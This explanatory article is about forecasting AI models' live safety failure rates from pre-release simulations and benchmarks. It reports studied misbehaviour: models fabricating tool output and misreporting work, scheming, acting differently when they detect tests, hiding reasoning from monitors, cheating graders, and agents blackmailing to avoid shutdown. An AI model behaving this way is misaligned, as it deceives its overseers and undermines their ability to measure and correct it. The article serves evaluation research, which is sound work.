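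### What makes a forecast good

A forecaster has to commit to the forecasts and the scoring rule before seeing the outcome, because anyone who has seen it can adjust the method until it fits, sometimes without noticing. Researchers can prove they did this by preregistering, which means depositing both in a dated entry in a public registry. The outcome must also come from new data on models that were not used to fit the forecast.

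When a forecast is calibrated, failures predicted at 10 per 100,000 turns occur about 10 times per 100,000 turns. Predicting only whether the rate will rise or fall is easier, and may be enough for a release decision if the developer mainly wants to know whether a failure will become more common. Both kinds of forecast should be compared with a naive baseline, and the obvious one for a new model is the old model's rate. If the two models behave alike, reusing that rate will give an accurate forecast without any new testing.

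*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's results, uses two measures of error. The first is the factor by which the forecast missed. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by 2×. To avoid dividing by zero when a failure never occurs, it estimates every rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures in N replies.

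For their formal tests they use the negative log-likelihood,

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate. A lower value means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. On average the true rate gets the lowest value, so a forecaster can't gain by shading the number up or down. However, this measure gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. For a failure with a small true rate θ, a forecast of half that rate costs about 0.19θ per reply. The same twofold error therefore costs a hundred times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times.

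### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, with settings and tools that resemble the real product.
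3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Freeze the graders.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix a prompt that tells another model what to look for. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were about content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying information removed. The sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding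 product, Codex. So the "real rate" is the rate in that part of the traffic, as judged by a fallible grader.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. Nobody could have tuned those forecasts to the outcomes, but they weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

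### Which way the rates moved

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, "Challenging Prompts", which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the content failures, so there were 27 changes to predict over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all 27 changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. When the failures that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover are included, the simulation got the direction right in 84 percent of the larger changes.

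Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so that test showed no change in three comparisons while the real rate changed by factors of 18, 2.5 and 5.6. In the ten comparisons where the hard prompts did show a change, they got the direction right seven times. It is fair to count the ties as misses, because a test that every model passes can't predict the direction of change, but the resulting score of 54 percent makes the hard prompts look closer to chance than they were.

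The hard prompts were also poor at forecasting levels. The invented company that forecast 5 failures per 100,000 turns relied on a fixed ratio of 400 to 1 between its benchmark rate and its live rate. Across OpenAI's models, the ratio between the two rates changed considerably. For harassment it fell from about 750 to 1 for GPT-5 to 330 to 1 for GPT-5.4, and for hate it fell from about 1,000 to 1 for GPT-5 to 120 to 1 for GPT-5.2.

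### The preregistered tests

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than copying GPT-5.2's rates would. The second was that it would do better than forecasts derived from the hard prompts. The researchers derived those forecasts by fitting a separate line for each kind of failure through the results of three earlier models, which is very little data.

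The table shows how many failures the simulation predicted more accurately than the baseline did. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the baseline.

| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
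| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that the team found during the analysis. One was in the code for the hard-prompt estimates, and the other was a wrong figure for how often GPT-5.2 fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7). Both had made the simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final result, in which the simulation did better than hard prompts, as confirmatory. Compared with GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation's average score was slightly better in the second row and slightly worse in the other two, and none of the three tests showed a clear advantage.

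The simulation lost overall in large part because of how the scoring rule weights common failures. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 322 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 127, while GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was much closer. Without this category, the simulation would have won on average. But anyone who excludes it should be prepared to exclude the simulation's best result too, which was on lying about tools. GPT-5.2's rate there was 65, the forecast was 198 and the actual rate was 207.

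Williams and colleagues found that the simulation forecast better than the old rates for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They argue that large changes matter most, which is reasonable. But using the old rates means forecasting no change, so that forecast must be off by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less in the second. Grouping failures by the size of the change, which nobody knows before release, therefore favours the simulation in the first group and the old rates in the second.

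### What a correlation of 0.91 means

Across all three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, based on 60 pairs of rates, one for each of the 20 failures at each release. Most of that correlation probably reflects the consistent differences in how rare the failures are. Whichever version is running, ChatGPT fabricates facts hundreds of times per 100,000 replies and produces extremist content fewer than five times. A forecaster who knows only that will get a high correlation, so the result is not strong evidence of forecasting skill.

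On a log scale, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates. GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87, so copying the last model does nearly as well. Comparing the forecast change from GPT-5.2 with the real change is a better test, because copying the last model can't help there. That correlation is about 0.39.

With only 20 failures, a single one can shift the correlation between forecast and real change a lot. Leaving out calculator hacking, the simulation's worst miss, raises it to about 0.73. So the simulation probably has some skill at forecasting change, beyond predicting which failures are common, but how much is uncertain.

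The median error across all the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was a modest 1.5×. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 failures, too high for seven and exact for one. Among the 11 content failures, eight forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

### The calculator-hacking miss

"Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it implied a large fall when the rate actually tripled.

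To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. The users' messages then come from the right period, so any remaining difference from the live rate must come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. They also compared that run with GPT-5.4 on the older GPT-5.2 prefixes, which isolates the effect of using old conversations. The two parts multiply:

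forecast / real rate = (old prefixes / new prefixes) × (new prefixes / real rate)

where "old prefixes" and "new prefixes" stand for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates on each set. The parts can also cancel. If old prefixes double the failure rate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software but can't know in advance what users will ask. However, they identified this likely cause only after the fact, and later forecasts will have to show whether the repair works.

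A model's failure rates change during its release, so even a perfect simulation could not produce a single number that is accurate for every week. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates from week to week during one model's release and found that the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. For the failures that varied most, the change between models was larger. Shifts in what users asked explain only part of the weekly variation, because OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during those weeks. Sampling from the most recent traffic might improve forecasts.

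The audit for new kinds of failure had a more limited test. According to the retrospective analysis, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more, and they found none. The threshold is based on a sample of 700,000 conversations, in which a behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average and have a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them occurs fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times, but the only evidence for this is one fairly common behaviour.

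### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a test that looks like ordinary use should give better forecasts. To measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from real use or a test, and searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. They call reasoning about graders or oversight "metagaming".

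| Where the transcripts came from | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means covertly working against instructions, and reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded. The judge mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

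The simulation looks much more like real use than the other tests. But the first column shows only that a model can tell the difference when asked, and the other two count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Realism also didn't prevent the calculator-hacking miss, which had a different cause.

### Agents and their tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

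To measure realism, they showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also ran GPT-5.4 on about 120,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks and got misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real records. This is a good check on the environment, but testing a forecast for a new model would also require that model's real rates.

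OpenAI has kept using the method, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls it "still experimental" and acknowledges that some estimates have significant biases. The card also says that the estimates for ChatGPT describe the model before other safety layers block anything, so OpenAI expects lower rates in the product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor that raises the flags relies on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour being harder to see. Williams and colleagues had warned that graders could miss some misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly or learn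 to obscure their intent.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether a public dataset could replace it. The dataset, WildChat, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. OpenAI took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models write the final reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

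The results appear in the main paper and in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The two sets of error figures differ because the post includes two more models.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error, misalignment failures | 2.5× | 3.6× |
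| Same, when the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Across all the failures, the paper reports an average error of 2.44× for predictions based on WildChat and 1.75× for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time. This is better than guessing, but an auditor relying on them would get more than a third of comparisons wrong.

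Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each kind of failure, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, lower than the 0.91 from the main simulation. But the 0.57 is more informative about differences between models, because each ranking covers only one kind of failure, so the result isn't affected by some failures being rarer than others.

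Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting finished work or lying about tool output. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the rest. That multiple can't come from the same calculation as the 3.6× in the table, because these six categories are most of the misalignment failures and would have raised the average far more. The exact size of the gap is therefore unclear, but larger errors in these categories make sense because people chatting with GPT-3.5 in 2023 rarely asked it to do work where these failures occur.

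They also used WildChat to compare companies. Fifteen models from four developers answered 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

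Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement with Petri's scores and don't choose between them. Everyday chats may carry a broad safety signal that extends to high-stakes behaviour. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, neither method would provide much evidence about the rare, serious cases. The second possibility resembles the problem of safety scores that mostly follow general capability. Release dates could also explain some of the agreement, because newer models tended to do better on both. Petri's scores come from another test, so agreement with them doesn't show that either method forecasts behaviour in real use.

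### What the simulation shows about causes

The simulation is also an experiment of a limited kind, because it can hold a conversation fixed while changing the model. Researchers can then see both models' replies to the same message, which live use never allows. Write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations. Then

r(X → Y) − r(Y → Y)

is the average effect on the next reply of replacing Y with X. Both models have to run in the simulated environment. If the researchers compared X's simulated rate with Y's live rate, they would mistake flaws in the simulation for effects of the new model.

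OpenAI made the proper comparison for GPT-5.5 by running it and GPT-5.4 on the same prefixes from internal coding work. According to OpenAI, the new model was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. Misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01 percent of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

In the ChatGPT simulations, the rate of help with violent crime fell from 26.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4. The live rate fell almost identically, from 24.9 to 15.9. The new model probably gives such help less often, but this is causal evidence only about replacing one whole model with another. The two can differ in pretraining data, size, safety training and many other ways, and the swap changes all of these at once. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the result to decide whether a particular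 round of safety training was worth its cost.

The simulation also covers only the new model's next reply, in a conversation where the earlier replies came from the old model. In real use, the user reacts to the new model's reply and the conversation continues. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in a preliminary experiment, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve.

### Failures too rare to sample

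A simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once, researchers need a sample of about 3 conversations divided by the failure's rate. A sample of 100,000 conversations gives that chance only for failures that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would still happen about 100 times a day.

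One way to forecast behaviour beyond the test is to estimate how likely a harmful reply is, even when none appears. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most predictable reply, but 74 percent got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

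Ten thousand replies per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. Each harmful reply x counts with weight

p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability that the original model gives the reply and q the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version gives a certain reply once in 50 tries and the original once in 500,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the researchers also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt says little about the next.

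Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by extrapolating across prompts. They measured the probability of a bad reply for each prompt in a small set, then estimated how the highest probability rises as the set grows. In their formula, the logarithm of that probability moves closer to zero by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a reduction of a third. Reducing it by another third gives about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or roughly 1 in 500, and the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore predict bad replies even when every test had ended in a refusal.

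The researchers fitted the line to the ten worst prompts and tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

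These tests covered only a difference in scale. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which was true in their experiments because a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real users change what they ask when a model gains a new ability or when someone publishes a new way around its refusals. Williams and colleagues say that if a new tool creates a new kind of catastrophic failure, old conversations may never trigger it, and reweighting them won't help. That is why OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for the worst a model can do. Red-teaming can find a catastrophic failure that no sample of past traffic contains, but it can't measure how often that failure will occur.

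## When does a score stop forecasting?

A forecast from a benchmark score assumes that scores and later behaviour are related in the new model as they were in earlier ones. In symbols,

E_new[Y | S = s] = E_old[Y | S = s]

where S is the score, Y is the failure rate in live use, and "old" refers to the models behind the forecasting formula. The invented company that expected 5 failures per 100,000 turns relied on this when it divided its benchmark rate of 2 percent by 400. Suppose the new model recognises the benchmark and therefore avoids half the failures it would otherwise have there. Without that recognition it would have failed on 4 percent of the prompts, so the company should expect 10 failures per 100,000 turns.

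Such a distortion makes a forecast wrong only if it differs between the old models and the new one. If all the earlier models had also avoided half their failures, the ratio of 400 to 1 would already reflect that, and the forecast of 5 would be right.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It affects a forecast only if the model detects signs of a test and behaves differently because of them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied both steps in 37 models with publicly available weights, from seven families and with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

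In a study of test detection, 37 models each read 500 chat transcripts and judged which came from tests. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best reached 0.714, against 0.819 for people in an earlier study. But much of the models' success came from sensitivity to layout. On a second set of prompts, where some real requests looked like exam questions and some test requests looked like casual chat, the best model scored only 0.622.

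To see whether behaviour changed, they sent 200 harmful requests from HarmBench to 35 models, in the original form and in four reframed versions. These are the average rates at which the models complied, for the original and the two versions that made a clear difference on average:

| Framing | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

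On average, the models complied least when the prompt described the situation as real, so these averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark scores overstate how safely a model will behave outside the test. Perhaps either sentence just makes a model more careful. The effects also varied a lot between models, and only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a reframed version and the original were statistically significant.

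In a separate experiment on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, firm refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when the same task was hypothetical instead of real. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so compliance hardly changed (11.2 to 11.4 percent). A hypothetical question also differs somewhat from a test.

The study's best causal evidence comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Here the vector was the average difference between the activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "evaluation" raised the rate by a similar amount. Random vectors had no such effect. So the model's internal representation of being in a test does affect its safety, but it makes the model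 less safe, whereas the usual worry is that models behave more safely when they detect a test. This result comes from one fairly small model, and steering three others at a single layer barely changed how well they detected tests.

Larger commercial models also show effects in both directions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent-safety tests with their behaviour in comparable live situations. All six did worse in the tests. In an experiment, telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. In OpenAI's example of how this could happen, a model realises that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes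 that the test rewards following every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the more familiar direction. Adding one line to a coding task, which described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57 to 53 percent. The result covers a single task and a single added line, which peralice chose as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures. But a change like this between versions is exactly what breaks a forecast. A formula fitted to Fable 5.1 would have had little awareness to allow for.

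### Suppressing awareness and testing again

A developer can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness inside the model and repeating the test. Anthropic has done this for several Claude models. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested from 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, depending on what the researchers suppressed. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent.

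In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases" in some of that model's misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic found limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the same pattern, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

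The obvious reading is that these models are somewhat easier to misuse than their ordinary test scores indicate. Anthropic offers another reading for Opus 4.6: the model may detect misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, and it may do the same with real users. In that case, suppressing this assessment disables a defence that works in live use, and the original score is the better forecast. To investigate this, Anthropic could check whether the same internal representations appear when real users attempt misuse.

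A null result is also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using steering to suppress awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models where the researchers tried it. That is some evidence against the worry, if the steering removed the awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it did, using a model that produces a particular marker when it takes its situation to be a test. A system prompt stating that the situation was not a test brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, while steering worked less well. If steering leaves much of the awareness in place, the measured effect of suppressing it will be too small.

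Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that translates internal activations into text. The model behaved well in a simulated emotional-support conversation that never mentioned grading, but the tool's output included "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the model apparently took the environment for a fake set up to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. These examples come mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

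For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The objection is fair, because a forecaster can't correct a score using the 43 percent alone. If awareness always made the model behave more safely, the forecast rate of misbehavior should be raised, and if it made the model careless about consequences it took to be fake, the forecast should be lowered.

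Some evaluators have decided that no correction is possible. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour when the model so often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

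### Safeguards that teach a model to spot tests

Awareness can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a model fails on 4 percent of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test and on 1 percent when it does. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts, its measured failure rate is

r × 1% + (1 − r) × 4%

Before safety training, the model recognises 20 percent of the benchmark prompts as tests, so it fails on 3.4 percent. The training uses prompts that resemble the benchmark, and afterwards the model recognises 80 percent, so it fails on 1.6 percent. The training caused this drop, so even a perfect experiment that compared the same model with and without the training would find it. But the failure rate in live use has not changed, because the model has no test to recognise there, so it would be a mistake to assume that the effect on the test carries over.

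Training can change a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. Longterm Wiki reports that training OpenAI's o3 not to scheme reduced scheming but raised its evaluation awareness from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. That increase can account for at most 2.2 points of the drop in scheming, even if the model would otherwise have schemed in every test it newly recognised. But unspoken awareness may have risen by more.

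Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, and that it said significantly more often than earlier models that it was in a test. Some of the improvement could come from this greater awareness, but we can't tell how much from the two reported trends. To find out, Anthropic would need to suppress awareness in both models and compare them again. In the invented example, both versions would fail on 4 percent of prompts once awareness was suppressed.

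Comparing only the transcripts in which neither version mentions a test is the same mistake as controlling for a mediator, because the training changed the model's awareness of being tested. The prompts that the trained model still fails to recognize as tests may also be unusual.

### Leaked answers

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training can score well without being better at the underlying task. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model with a search tool can also find them during the test. In some runs of BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

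Finding a leak doesn't show how much it raised the score, and neither does comparing leaked questions with unleaked ones, since the leaked ones may be easier or more popular. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by controlling what each model saw. Singh wrote 2,048 new coding tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on a private fact that nobody could infer from the task, such as which of four thresholds belonged to a given key.

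Singh then split the tasks in half and trained two copies of each model, each on the private facts for one half. For every task, one copy had seen the answer and the other had not, so comparing them controls for the task's difficulty. The paper describes the split as balanced by task type and position of the right answer, but does not describe it as random. Randomization matters less than usual here because each task is compared with itself.

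| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four 95 percent intervals exclude zero. The copies without the answer scored about 25 percent, as guessing among four options would, so the whole gain came from exposure.

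These numbers can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Each private fact appeared 32 times in each of two formats during a short extra round of training, which is very different from one blog post among trillions of words. On an ordinary benchmark, a capable model could also answer many questions without the leak, so the leak would raise its score less. Singh trained only one copy for each half, model and language, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. These were also coding tasks, and leaked safety prompts may not have effects of the same size. The mechanism could still be the same, because a model could learn to refuse 2,000 published prompts and remain as likely as before to help with a harmful prompt it hadn't seen.

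### Answering a question instead of acting

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do. An agent's model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it information, memory and tools and carries out its commands.

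One example is a model that learns it is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a few short paragraphs that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. An agent in the real situation would receive a stream of lunch plans, fire-safety documents and file listings, with the replacement mentioned in passing in a cheerful email. It would have to notice the replacement, think of copying itself without being prompted, and do so in many small steps, each of which might look harmless. It would also have a memory and a planning routine, which the questionnaire leaves out.

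Several findings suggest that a model's behaviour in chat doesn't predict its behaviour as an agent. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In one study, standard safety training of a misaligned model fixed its behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In another, agents from all the leading providers used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96 percent of cases, although the user's request was harmless. That scenario was staged, so the agents may have recognised the test and behaved differently than they would in real use.

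Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Their argument is strongest against reading a questionnaire score as a direct measure of safety. The score is still useful for forecasting if models that give worse answers also behave worse as agents, even when no model describes its own behaviour correctly, just as a benchmark rate 400 times the live rate can be useful. To settle whether this holds, researchers would have to give the same models a questionnaire and a matching set of agent tasks and correlate the results. The studies Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite mostly show that average behaviour differs between chat and agents, which is compatible with a high correlation.

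Any correlation between a benchmark score and the outcome it forecasts is likely to be unstable, because the scaffold can change while the model and its score stay the same. In one study, a better scaffold raised the share of a model's machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 percent. This was a gain in capability, but an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. A forecast fitted to last year's scaffold could therefore fail even if nobody retrains the model.

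### Optimising the score

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Developers who rely on such scores will try to raise them, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

The causal form of the law applies when a score and an outcome share a cause, as they share capability in the invented market. The old relation between them survives if a developer raises the score through that cause, but the forecast becomes too optimistic if the developer instead trains the model on benchmark-style prompts. This can happen without cheating, because a team that tries many training recipes and keeps whatever raises the score will tend to keep some that work only on the test.

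Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10 percent of runs in peralice's own benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated on about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in the grader of an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its honeypot score is a bad forecast for ordinary work. Even then, the mismatch wouldn't show that Anthropic trained on honeypots, since the model may have recognised them.

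Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed forecasts that change the thing they forecast. Let θ be a forecasting formula and D(θ) the data that arise once people have responded to it. A formula θ* is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

A formula is stable if refitting it after people have responded to it gives the same formula. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting reaches a stable formula if people's response is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

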